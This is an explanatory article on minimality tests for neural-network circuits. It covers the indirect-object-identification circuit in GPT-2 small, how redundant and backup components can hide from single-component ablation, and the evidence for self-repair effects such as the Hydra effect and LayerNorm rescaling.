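# Minimality tests for neural network circuits and the problem of redundant components

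## What a circuit is and what minimality claims

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour, such as working out which of two people in a sentence receives a gift. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. Researchers who propose a circuit claim that its parts do the job and that an explanation can leave out the rest of the network. They usually also claim that the circuit needs every one of its parts, and a minimality test checks that claim. The obvious test is to remove a part and see whether the behaviour suffers. But trained networks often have several parts that can do the same job, so the behaviour may survive the removal of a part the network normally uses, and it is then unclear whether the circuit needs that part.

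### The network as a graph

Most circuit research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. In each layer, two kinds of unit add to these vectors. Attention heads move information between tokens. For example, a head can move information about an earlier name to the last word of a sentence. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, which are small feed-forward networks) process each token's vector separately. Researchers call the running total of these additions the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more probable that entry is as the next token.

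The computational graph represents this flow of information. Its nodes are the attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge runs from one node to any later node that can read its output. Since every unit adds its output to the same running total, edges can skip layers, so a head in layer 2 can feed a head in layer 9 directly. Much of this work uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes its usual graph, which has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers as nodes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) searched a graph of GPT-2 small with about 32,000 edges. Researchers can also choose a finer graph, with a node for every neuron or a separate node for the same head at each position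 in the sentence. "Component" refers to both nodes and edges.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit C as a subgraph of the full graph M that is responsible for some behaviour. The paper supplied most of the field's vocabulary and the example that later work keeps returning to.

### The task and its score

The example is indirect object identification, or IOI. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They call the correct name IO, for indirect object, and the incorrect name, which appears twice, S, for subject.

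To say how well a network does this, one needs a number. The task metric F is the average, over many sentences, of the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one:

F(C) = average over sentences X of [logit of IO − logit of S], when C runs on X.

For the whole of GPT-2 small, F(M) = 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference between two logits is the logarithm of a probability ratio, so 3.56 corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases.

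Conmy and colleagues instead compare the entire output distributions of circuit and model by their KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *MechRL* (2026), which trains a program to prune graphs automatically, rescales that divergence so that a circuit with every edge cut scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1.

### Running a circuit on its own

Measuring F(M) only requires running the model. F(C) is harder to measure because the components in C take input from components outside it. Ablation, also called knockout, handles this by replacing the output of each outside component with a value that lacks the task information, while everything else computes as usual.

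Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation, or input swapping, sets it to the component's output on a different input.

None of the three is neutral. Zero is an arbitrary value for a network, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, and later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice and used means instead. They averaged over sentences that follow the IOI templates but have three unrelated names, because every IOI sentence repeats a name and an average over IOI sentences would still carry the information that a name is repeated. A mean can also be a value that the head never produces. If a head's outputs lie on a circle, for example, their mean lies at the centre. This is one reason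 Conmy and colleagues prefer to swap inputs.

The choice of ablation value can decide the result. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how language models pick up invented labels from examples in the prompt. In the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, they kept 67 heads, ablated all the others at the last position of the prompt, and measured how much the model still preferred the right label, in natural-log units. With made-up words as labels, the intact model scored +1.13. When they ablated with averages taken over ordinary text, their 67 heads scored −0.79, a random set of the same size −0.83, and no heads at all −0.82, so the test did not distinguish the circuit from a random set or from no heads. When they used averages over matching prompts instead, the test did distinguish the circuit, and an enlarged set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the intact model's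 score.

The phrase "everything outside the circuit" also leaves open whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node removes its contribution to every later component, while ablating an edge, as Conmy and colleagues do, removes the node's contribution to only one of them. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that Wang's group specified the IOI circuit by its edges but tested it by ablating nodes, and reports that the evaluation of a circuit is highly sensitive to such choices.

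### Twenty-six heads

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI behaviour back from the output and identified 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with heads and layers both counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Push that name's logit down |
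| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the Name Movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Mark a name that has occurred before |
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Pass information about a token to the one after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Mark the repeated name by another route |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over after ablation of the Name Movers |

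Together they find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. In the example sentence, the early heads mark the second "John" as a repetition. At the end of the sentence, the S-Inhibition heads read that mark and lower the attention that the Name Mover heads would otherwise pay to "John". The Name Movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy whatever they attend to.

The two other classes fit the procedure less well. Negative Name Movers also attend to the right name, but they lower its logit, so ablating them raises F. Wang and colleagues guessed that they help the model hedge its predictions. *Copy Suppression* (2023) later identified the function of both heads as lowering the logit of a token that the model is already on course to predict. The researchers found the Backup Name Movers by ablating the regular ones, and these backup heads do not normally move the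 name to the output. The researchers included the eight heads with effects above a 2% threshold, a choice they called arbitrary, and reported that a different selection changes the circuit's behaviour little.

All 26 components of the IOI circuit are attention heads. These experiments all leave the MLP layers intact, and the model fails the task without the MLPs after the first layer (F = −1.1). The circuit is therefore a claim about which heads matter when the MLPs are working.

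### Faithful and complete

A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well alone as the full model does, that is, if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The 26-head circuit scores about 3.10 and the full model scores 3.56, a gap of 0.46, or 13% of the full model's score.

A small gap is weaker evidence than it seems. Wang and colleagues also scored a naïve circuit made of the Name Movers, the S-Inhibition heads and two heads from each of the three early classes, with no Backup or Negative heads. It has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, and its gap is only 0.1, so judged by faithfulness alone it is the better circuit.

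A faithful circuit can omit components whose effect appears only when others are ablated. Suppose a model contains two copies of the same machinery, C₁ and C₂, and succeeds if either one works. Let F be 3 when the task succeeds and 0 when it fails. C₁ alone scores 3, the same as the model, so it is perfectly faithful. If we ablate C₁ in both, the circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the model still has C₂ and scores 3. Someone who knew only about C₁ would wrongly predict that the model fails without it.

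Completeness requires the circuit C and the model M to behave similarly when the same components are removed from both: for every set K of components in C, the gap |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. Wang and colleagues could not test all of the roughly 67 million subsets of their 26-head circuit, so they sampled. Random subsets and whole classes of heads produced small gaps for their circuit and large ones for the naïve circuit. But a greedy search, which added heads to K one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found gaps of up to 3.09 even for their circuit. The sets it found mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret them. The standard example of a circuit is therefore fairly faithful but not complete.

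Some later papers use "completeness" for a measurement that takes less compute. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) defines it as the fraction of the model's performance that remains after ablating the circuit itself, with 0 as the ideal, and reports a score of 0.2 for an 11-neuron circuit. This amounts to checking only K = C, and it gives little information about other choices of K.

### Why a third demand

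A circuit that includes the entire model is perfectly faithful and complete, but worthless as an explanation. If C is the entire model M, then |F(M) − F(M)| is zero. Removing any K from both C and M leaves two identical networks, so every completeness gap is zero too. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, similarly observe that the full model is both necessary and sufficient for everything it does.

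The same paper gives a less extreme example from practice. Chang and Bergen trained masks that switch individual parameters on or off, looking for subnetworks that predict the next word from the current word alone. With no penalty on size, most of their subnetworks kept about half of the model's parameters, because keeping or removing most parameters made no difference. With a penalty, 0.17% of the parameters of a one-billion-parameter model were enough to track such predictions closely (a correlation of 0.959). Matching a behaviour does not by itself favour small subnetworks, so to find a small one, the search must also penalise size.

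Minimality requires that a circuit contain no component it could do without. Researchers agree on this requirement but define it differently. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) stresses that minimality is meaningless without a criterion for faithfulness, such as a KL divergence below some threshold. Tests also differ in how they remove components. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that fit formulas to data, runs the circuit alone, ablates each component in turn, and requires each removal to reduce performance by at least a fixed amount. Wang and colleagues accept a component if removing it matters after some set K of other components has been removed. All 26 heads in their circuit passed this test, though some only narrowly.

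He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, look for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer. They run GPT-2 small on one IOI sentence, replace the chosen heads' outputs with their outputs on a second sentence, and count how often the model gives the second sentence's answer. Three heads are enough, and no pair is. This does not contradict Wang's 26-head circuit. The three heads only have to carry the answer while the rest of the model keeps running, whereas the 26 have to compute it with every other head ablated.

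The disagreement matters in practice. Gao and Gao describe "reader" heads in Qwen3-4B that fetch the matching label from the prompt. Ablating the most important reader lowers performance by 0.09, and ablating twenty readers together lowers it by 0.74. They conclude that no single reader is necessary in the intact network. They add that Wang's criterion is weaker than theirs and that they have not run it, so it is unknown whether those readers would pass.

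"Needed", then, might mean that removing a component from the intact network harms the behaviour, that removing it does so once some other set of components is gone, or that every faithful circuit must include it. These readings lead to different conclusions about a Backup Name Mover, which adds little while the Name Movers work but matters once they are gone. The 13-head circuit is faithful without it.

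## Removing one component at a time and what redundancy hides

The most direct way to check whether a component is needed is to ablate it, leave the rest in place, and measure how far the task metric F falls. Researchers sometimes run this single-removal test on the circuit C, with everything outside it already ablated, and compute F(C) − F(C without v) for a component v. They can also run it on the intact model M and compute F(M) − F(M without v). Either difference could be called "the effect of ablating v", but the two can differ by the full value of F. *Explaining the Explainer* removes components from a circuit running alone, whereas Gao and Gao's finding that no single reader head is necessary comes from the intact model.

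A toy model with three heads shows the disagreement. Heads H1 and H2 each write, in parallel, a mark into the residual stream that identifies the right answer. Head A, in a later layer, reads the mark and turns it into a preference for that answer. F is 4 if A and at least one of H1 and H2 are present, and 0 otherwise.

| Heads present | F |
|---|---|
| A, H1, H2 | 4 |
| A, H1 | 4 |
| A, H2 | 4 |
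| H1, H2 | 0 |
| A | 0 |
| H1 | 0 |
| H2 | 0 |
| none | 0 |

In the intact model, ablating A lowers F from 4 to 0. Ablating either H1 or H2 leaves F at 4 because the other still works, so the test identifies A but misses H1 and H2. Yet ablating both destroys the behaviour. A researcher who discarded H1 and H2 because ablating each one alone didn't change F would be left with only A, and F would be 0.

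The circuit made of A and H1 scores 4, the same as the model, so it is perfectly faithful. Ablating H1 lowers F from 4 to 0 in this circuit but has no effect in the intact model. Both results are correct, because the first measures what H1 contributes when H2 is gone and the second measures what it contributes when H2 is working. A head can also matter in the intact model but not in the circuit. This happens if it only cancels interference from a component outside the circuit, since that interference is already gone in the circuit.

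The two versions are easy to confuse in published results. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a circuit of only three edges for the IOI task in GPT-2. The edges form a single path from the input to the first MLP layer, then to head 10.7, then to the output. With every other edge set to zero, this path prefers the right name in 86.7% of sentences. Cutting any edge of the isolated path would disconnect the output from the input. In the full model, however, cutting any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or 99.9%, while cutting any two or all three lowered it to about 31%. Chen and colleagues describe the single cuts as removals "within" the three-edge circuit, but the full model's other edges, about 32,000 of them, stayed active. The results therefore show that the full model can do without any one of these edges, not that the three-edge circuit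 can.

A zero effect in the intact model is therefore ambiguous, because ablating an irrelevant head would give the same result as ablating H1. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), which works out the effects of ablation in an idealised transformer block, also warns against dismissing a component just because ablating it had no effect.

### Overdetermination and silent backup

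The table of F doesn't show what H2 does while H1 is working. H2 might write its mark all the time, or only when H1's mark is missing. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) sets out the terms philosophers of causation use for these two arrangements. In overdetermination, several sufficient causes are active together, like two simultaneous fatal shots. In preemption, which includes the case of a backup component, two routes could each have produced the outcome, but only one operates and it keeps the other from operating.

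Suppose each working head writes a mark of strength 1, and A gives its full output whenever the marks add up to at least 1.

| Run | H1 writes | H2 writes (overdetermination) | H2 writes (silent backup) | F in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| H1 ablated | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| H2 ablated | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two cases differ only in H2's output in the first row. An experimenter who ablates heads and records F will get the same results for both, even after trying every subset. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to look at H2's output during the intact run.

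One can also ablate H1 while holding H2's output at its intact-run value. If H2 was already writing in the intact run, its contribution remains and F stays at 4. If H2 was an inactive backup, it stays inactive and F falls to 0. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern's definition of cause uses the same procedure. The experimenter may fix some variables at their actual values, then looks for a smallest set of changes that prevents the outcome. In the toy model, this definition makes H1 a cause by itself in the backup case, H1 and H2 a joint cause under overdetermination, and A a cause in both cases.

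Redundant causes can also contribute unequally. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) discusses a poisoning in which Julie gives Bob a full lethal dose and Jane gives him half of one. Earlier definitions by Halpern and Judea Pearl count Jane as a cause of his death. Under Halpern's later definition, the verdict depends on what else Julie could have done. If she could have given nothing, changing her action alone saves Bob, and Jane is not a cause. If her only alternative was half a dose, Bob survives only if both women act differently, and Jane becomes a cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no good reason for Jane's status to depend on Julie's options.

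Ablation has the same weakness, because the choice of ablation value determines whether other heads can compensate for the ablated one. Suppose H1 writes 1 and H2 writes 0.5. Zero ablation of H1 leaves a total of 0.5 and F falls to 0, so H1 looks indispensable while H2 looks idle. Now suppose we use mean ablation, and each head's average output is half of what it writes on the task. Ablating H1 leaves 0.5 from H1 and 0.5 from H2, which is enough for A, so F stays at 4. Ablating either head alone now has no effect, and F falls only when both are ablated.

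### Many small contributions

A small effect in the single-removal test can also come from additive sharing, where many components each supply part of the score. Suppose that ten heads each add 0.4 to the logit difference, so that F = 4. Ablating any one head gives 3.6, ablating two gives 3.2, and ablating all ten gives 0. A researcher who counts only drops above 0.5 would discard all ten heads, even though together they produce the whole behaviour. Testing on more sentences with a lower threshold will detect these heads, but it will not detect H1, whose effect in the intact model is exactly zero.

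Subtracting two components' separate effects from the effect of ablating both distinguishes the two situations. The result is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 for two of the ten heads and 4 − 0 − 0 = 4 for H1 and H2. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a language model with logical operations built into its feed-forward layers. Ablating a single unit there changed the model's next-word predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. The paper attributes this to "redundancy, not irrelevance", partly because ablating a block of units together had a larger effect than the separate effects would predict. Without that joint result, irrelevance would have been the simpler explanation.

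Published findings do not always include enough to make this comparison. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small still performed well on IOI after they knocked out any single MLP layer except the first, whereas knocking out all eleven later layers lowers F from 3.56 to −1.1. If those layers contributed equally and additively, knocking out one would lower F by about 0.4, and the model could still easily be said to perform well. Redundancy would also fit that description.

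The metric can also make additive sharing look like redundancy. Suppose one scores the ten heads by accuracy, meaning how often the right answer beats the wrong one. The right answer wins as long as F is above zero, so one head is enough, and ablating the other nine doesn't change accuracy. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that, because many components usually contribute and no single one is decisive, an all-or-nothing metric can make a substantial contributor look unimportant, or give all the credit to whichever one happens to change the model's answer. They recommend continuous metrics such as the logit difference for exploratory work.

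The three-edge results are accuracies, so a cut could have halved the model's margin and still left accuracy at 99.9%. But additive sharing does not easily explain the whole pattern. If each edge contributed an equal share of the margin, cutting three should do more damage than cutting two, yet accuracy was about 31% in both cases.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found additive effects and apparent redundancy in the same neurons. He gave three small language models two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). He then overwrote 12 MLP neurons with the values they take on the simpler question of who the main character is (Simba), and checked whether the model now preferred "Simba". Overwriting all 12 flipped the answer for 28 of 32 combinations of model and question. In 17 of those 28, the 12 neurons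 contained two non-overlapping groups that each flipped the answer on their own.

The underlying effects were close to additive, although this looks like overdetermination. A sum of single-neuron effects, scaled down by about a fifth, accounted for 84–90% of the variation between subsets. Separate groups sufficed in 13 of 15 cases where the model's initial preference had a margin under 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 cases with a larger margin. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data, and the study is small, so the exact split deserves little weight. The direction of the difference is what one would expect if several modest effects were each enough to overcome a narrow margin.

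### Mueller's argument

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) generalises the problem of H1 and H2 into an argument against the way researchers search for circuits. He starts with ablation. When researchers switch off a component to see whether the output changes, they rely on a counterfactual theory of causation, which goes back to David Hume and which the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973. On this theory, an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have occurred without it. Lawyers and philosophers call this the but-for test.

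His next premise is that the but-for test misses causes when each is sufficient on its own. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. It would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so the test implies that neither rock broke it. Philosophers have long considered this result a defect of the test. Lewis held that this kind of dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. A common repair, as *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) describes it, is to ask whether the effect would depend on the event under some contingency, such as the other rock missing. Wang's minimality criterion is a similar repair because it tests a head after removing others.

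Mueller's third premise is that redundancy is rare in everyday events but very common in neural networks, where a layer may contain thousands of neurons acting at once. He cites work showing that researchers can prune large models, or train smaller ones to imitate them, without much loss of performance. He suggests that redundancy could arise when two neurons both raise the activation of a third, whose response levels off. Either neuron alone brings the third close to its maximum activation, so ablating one of them barely lowers that activation.

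From these premises he concludes that methods which ablate components one at a time have low recall, meaning they find only a fraction of the components involved in a behaviour. Nobody knows how large that fraction is or which kinds of component are missing. He objects to giving up even a modest amount of recall for a tractable search, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the findings would then be biased against those kinds. He also argues that graded effects do not solve the problem, because researchers still apply a threshold to make a yes-or-no decision about what belongs in the circuit.

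The third premise is the weakest. A model that survives pruning has spare capacity, but this is compatible with many small additive contributions as well as with overdetermination. Mueller concedes much of this, writing in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when several components produce the same effect, their contributions will often be additive, so each one is detectable. Wang and colleagues also thought training was unlikely to select for perfectly redundant modules, though they considered redundancy more likely on a narrow slice of the training data. For example, two heads that do different jobs across ordinary text may do the same thing on IOI sentences.

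Chen and colleagues claim to have since found redundant circuits that are active together in normal operation, unlike backups that become active only after a failure. They trained masks to select edges in GPT-2 and penalised any overlap with an earlier selection, which gave them two IOI circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges with only 96 in common. Each has perfect accuracy with every other edge set to zero. This shows that each set of edges suffices in isolation. It is weaker evidence about the intact run, because a set of edges can produce the right answer when all other edges are set to zero without having driven the answer in the intact run.

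Mueller classifies the known backup heads as preemption and thinks they are easier to find than overdetermining components. Ablating one component at a time reveals the main head, and repeating the search with that head ablated reveals the backup. This works because real backups are imperfect. It would fail for a perfect backup, as in the toy model, where ablating H1 leaves F at 4. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost contribution. With a backup like that, ablating H1 would lower F from 4 to 2.8, while ablating H2 would change nothing. Overdetermination gives no such starting point, so Mueller expects that researchers will have to search over sets of components.

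### Rerunning the network

An experimenter can run a network again on the same sentence with any set of components removed, whereas the bottle shatters once and we can only argue about what would have happened without either rock. Ablating H1 and H2 together takes one more run and reveals what the two single ablations missed. Mueller also notes that researchers have complete control over a network's computation. He therefore keeps the counterfactual theory and objects only to applying it to one component at a time.

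The remaining problem is the number of tests. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP layers, which form 12,090 pairs and 620,620 triples. Testing every pair is feasible, but it reveals only two-way redundancy. If three heads can each do the job, ablation has an effect only when it removes all three. The finer graph has 32,000 edges, which form about 512 million pairs.

Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise, adding one component at a time to the set. But greedy search chooses components by their effect, and exactly redundant components show none at the first step. In the toy model, the search would pick A, after which F is 0 and cannot fall further. If A is excluded from the search, H1 and H2 look the same as every irrelevant head until one of them is in the set. An imperfect backup leaves some effect to detect, so greedy search should do better there.

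He also recommends testing in both directions, by ablating a component where it is active and inserting its activation where it is not. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why this helps. If either of two heads suffices for a behaviour, removing one from the normal run has no effect, but copying its output into a corrupted run, on a sentence that lacks the relevant information, restores the behaviour. If the behaviour requires both heads, removing one breaks it, and copying in the output of only one does not restore it.

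In the toy model, inserting H1's output into a corrupted run supplies the mark, A reads it, and F rises to 4, so the method finds H1. It finds H2 in the same way. This result depends on A reading the mark. If the output instead needed both the mark and a separate contribution from A, inserting any single head would leave F at 0, and the two directions together would still find only A.

Mueller also suggests using more varied data, because components that behave alike on one narrow task may behave differently on others, and developing search methods on small networks built to contain overdetermination and preemption.

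If a group is small enough, one can test every subset instead of searching. Yavuz did this with his 12 neurons, measuring all 4,096 subsets for every question. But he first had to choose the 12. He ranked neurons by a gradient-based estimate of their individual effects, then took the six with the strongest measured effects and the next six by the estimate. As he acknowledges, this favours neurons that matter individually. A pair like H1 and H2, where neither has an effect while the other works, would probably have been left out.

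## How much redundancy trained models contain

Wang and colleagues came across redundancy in GPT-2 small while checking whether they had overlooked any heads. They had found three Name Movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output, and most other roles in their circuit also had several heads each. When they knocked out all three Name Movers at once, the model's logit difference of 3.56 fell by only about 0.18, or 5%.

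After knocking out the Name Movers, the researchers repeated the search that had found them. For each head, they swapped in its output from a sentence with three unrelated names and let the change reach the logits without passing through any other head. Several heads that had helped slightly before the knockout were now the main contributors. The researchers set aside heads that already had another role, applied their 2% threshold, and called the remaining eight Backup Name Movers.

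The word "backup" fits only four of these eight heads well. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like ordinary Name Movers, but 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, and 11.2 and 9.7 attend mostly to the wrong name.

The two Negative Name Movers contributed to the recovery along with the backup heads. They normally lower the right name's logit, but after the knockout they lowered it less, and one of them, 10.7, began to raise it. Later studies found both changes, new support and weaker opposition, in larger models.

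### Direct and total effects

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements. A typical prompt is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball".

McGrath and colleagues measured the importance of each layer in two ways. The direct effect is the amount that the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. Calculating it requires no ablation, because the residual stream is a sum and each layer's share can be converted into logits separately. The total effect is the change in the same logit when they ablate the layer and let all later layers respond. They ablated a layer by replacing its output with its output from other prompts,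 using 15 replacements for each ablation.

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect on the output. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it.

To find out why, they measured every later layer's direct effect again with the ablation in place. In the examples they show, ablating one attention layer caused a slightly later attention layer to contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster of Greek myth that regrows severed heads. The late MLP layers, which had been lowering the preferred answer's logit, also lowered it less.

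In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logits. The size of the lost direct effect best predicted the later layers' response at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variation. Most of the response at that depth came from weaker opposition by MLP layers, whereas later attention layers contributed more after ablations nearer the input. Recovery was incomplete at every layer past the thirteenth.

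This comparison detects redundancy only in what a component writes straight to the output. Early layers have almost no direct effect, although ablating them does a lot of damage. The toy heads H1 and H2, which only write a mark for another head to read, would show no direct effect and no total effect, so the comparison would not detect their redundancy. The 70% figure therefore covers only one kind of redundancy.

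### Single heads on ordinary text

An attention layer is a large thing to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed one head at a time and used text from the Pile, a broad collection on which the Pythia family of models was trained. They define self-repair as

self-repair = (change in the right token's logit) − (change in the ablated head's direct effect).

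Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If we ablate the head and nothing else responds, the logit falls by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network compensated for 60% of the head's lost contribution.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" measured every attention head in Pythia-1B over a million tokens, then repeated the work on other models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B. Most heads matter on only a few tokens, so the comparison between models used the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair, meaning that later components compensated when the head was ablated. As in Pythia-1B, this compensation was incomplete on average.

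The averages hide large differences between tokens. The same head could show almost no repair on one token and more than full repair on another, where removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For some heads, the direct effect on a token did not predict the damage from ablation at all. Rushing and Nanda conclude that a simple rule, such as 70% repair for every late head, is false, so a researcher can't correct a single-removal result by scaling it up by a fixed factor.

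They are less worried about circuit discovery than this might suggest. A few components usually have far larger effects than the others, and these still stand out even if repair hides half of their effect. The risk of misclassification is greatest for components near the cut-off, because the amount of repair varies from head to head and can push one head below the cut-off while leaving a similar one above it.

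### What makes up the loss

When we ablate a head, three changes can keep a logit from falling as far as the head's direct effect predicts. In an invented example, the right token's logit is 10 in the intact model, and the head contributes 1.0 of that.

| What happens elsewhere | Change outside the ablated head | Fall in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 1.0 |
| A later head takes over | its contribution goes from 0 to +0.7 | 0.3 |
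| Opposition disappears | a later neuron's contribution goes from −0.7 to 0 | 0.3 |
| The final scaling changes | everything that remains grows by 2% | 0.82 |

The scaling change comes from layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length before the model computes the logits. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If S is the scaling factor before ablation and S′ the factor after it, then for a head in the last layer

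change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

If S/S′ = 1.02, the original logit is 10 and the lost direct effect is 1.0, the logit changes by 0.2 − 1.02 = −0.82, even though no other head or neuron has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda isolated this effect in Pythia-160M by studying heads in the last layer, where no later head or MLP can respond. For one such head, the scaling moved in the direction that causes repair on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating a head that had been helping could even raise the correct token's logit.

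Across models, they estimate that scaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they describe this figure as a rough indication. To get a usable average, they capped each token's value between 0 and 100%. On many tokens the scaling repair was larger than the head's direct effect, so the average could partly reflect full repair on a minority of tokens rather than 30% repair on every token.

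Some MLP neurons partly cancel what earlier components wrote. When an earlier component is removed, these neurons have less to cancel, which offsets part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and found that a small number of neurons account for much of it. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But different neurons compensated on different text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens with the strongest repair. A researcher adding these neurons to a circuit would therefore need different lists for different prompts.

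*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, from Pythia-410M one after another. As the remaining retrieval heads contributed less, backup components contributed more. The removals also weakened the copy-suppression heads, which oppose an answer the model is already on course to give, and by the tenth removal their opposition had almost vanished. Less opposition helps repair the damage, but opposition can only fall to zero, so this source of repair runs out once enough heads are gone.

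### Whether dropout explains it

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup behaviour came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network at each step so that it can't depend too heavily on any one of them. GPT-2's design includes dropout, which would encourage a network to develop spare components.

Dropout cannot be the general explanation, because Chinchilla shows the Hydra effect and was trained without any form of dropout. Dropout may still add to the redundancy in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues note that the ability to compensate for ablated layers looks wasteful, since nobody ablates layers in ordinary use. They suggest that training may occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that can cope with the loss. They call this conjecture and did not test it.

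Dropout might even reduce one source of apparent repair. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average was about −0.2, so each layer partly undid the work of the one before it. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern. Patrawala and colleagues suggest the use of dropout in these two families as a possible reason, but the evidence is thin because there are only two of them and they differ from the others in many ways.

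### Mechanism or artefact

Ablation can put a network into a state that no real input would produce, so the response may reveal little about how the network normally works. Rushing and Nanda concluded that the part of self-repair caused by LayerNorm is a by-product of arithmetic, though they had first assumed that training had selected for self-repair. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream most, or holding the LayerNorm factor fixed during ablation.

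*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests whether repair is a general reaction to disturbance, in which case any disturbance of the same size should cause it. In an image model that combines attention with another type of layer, the paper compares ablating a block with making changes of the same size at the same place that are unrelated to what the block computed. The compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the change. This is evidence against a purely generic reaction, at least in that model, but it does not show whether other components took over the block's work or stopped opposing its output, because both depend on that output.

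Loss of opposition is hard to classify as either an artefact or a repair. In the table's example, the head adds 1.0 and the neuron subtracts 0.7 when the model runs normally, so the pair contributes 0.3. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's opposition, so the total falls by 0.3. Based on experiments with four instruction-tuned models and the IOI circuit, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of what researchers have called self-repair is loss of opposition. On its account, a later unit opposes an earlier one by a fixed amount in the intact model, and the apparent repair after ablation is only the release of that opposition. Zero, mean and resample ablation then differ in how much of the earlier unit's output they remove.

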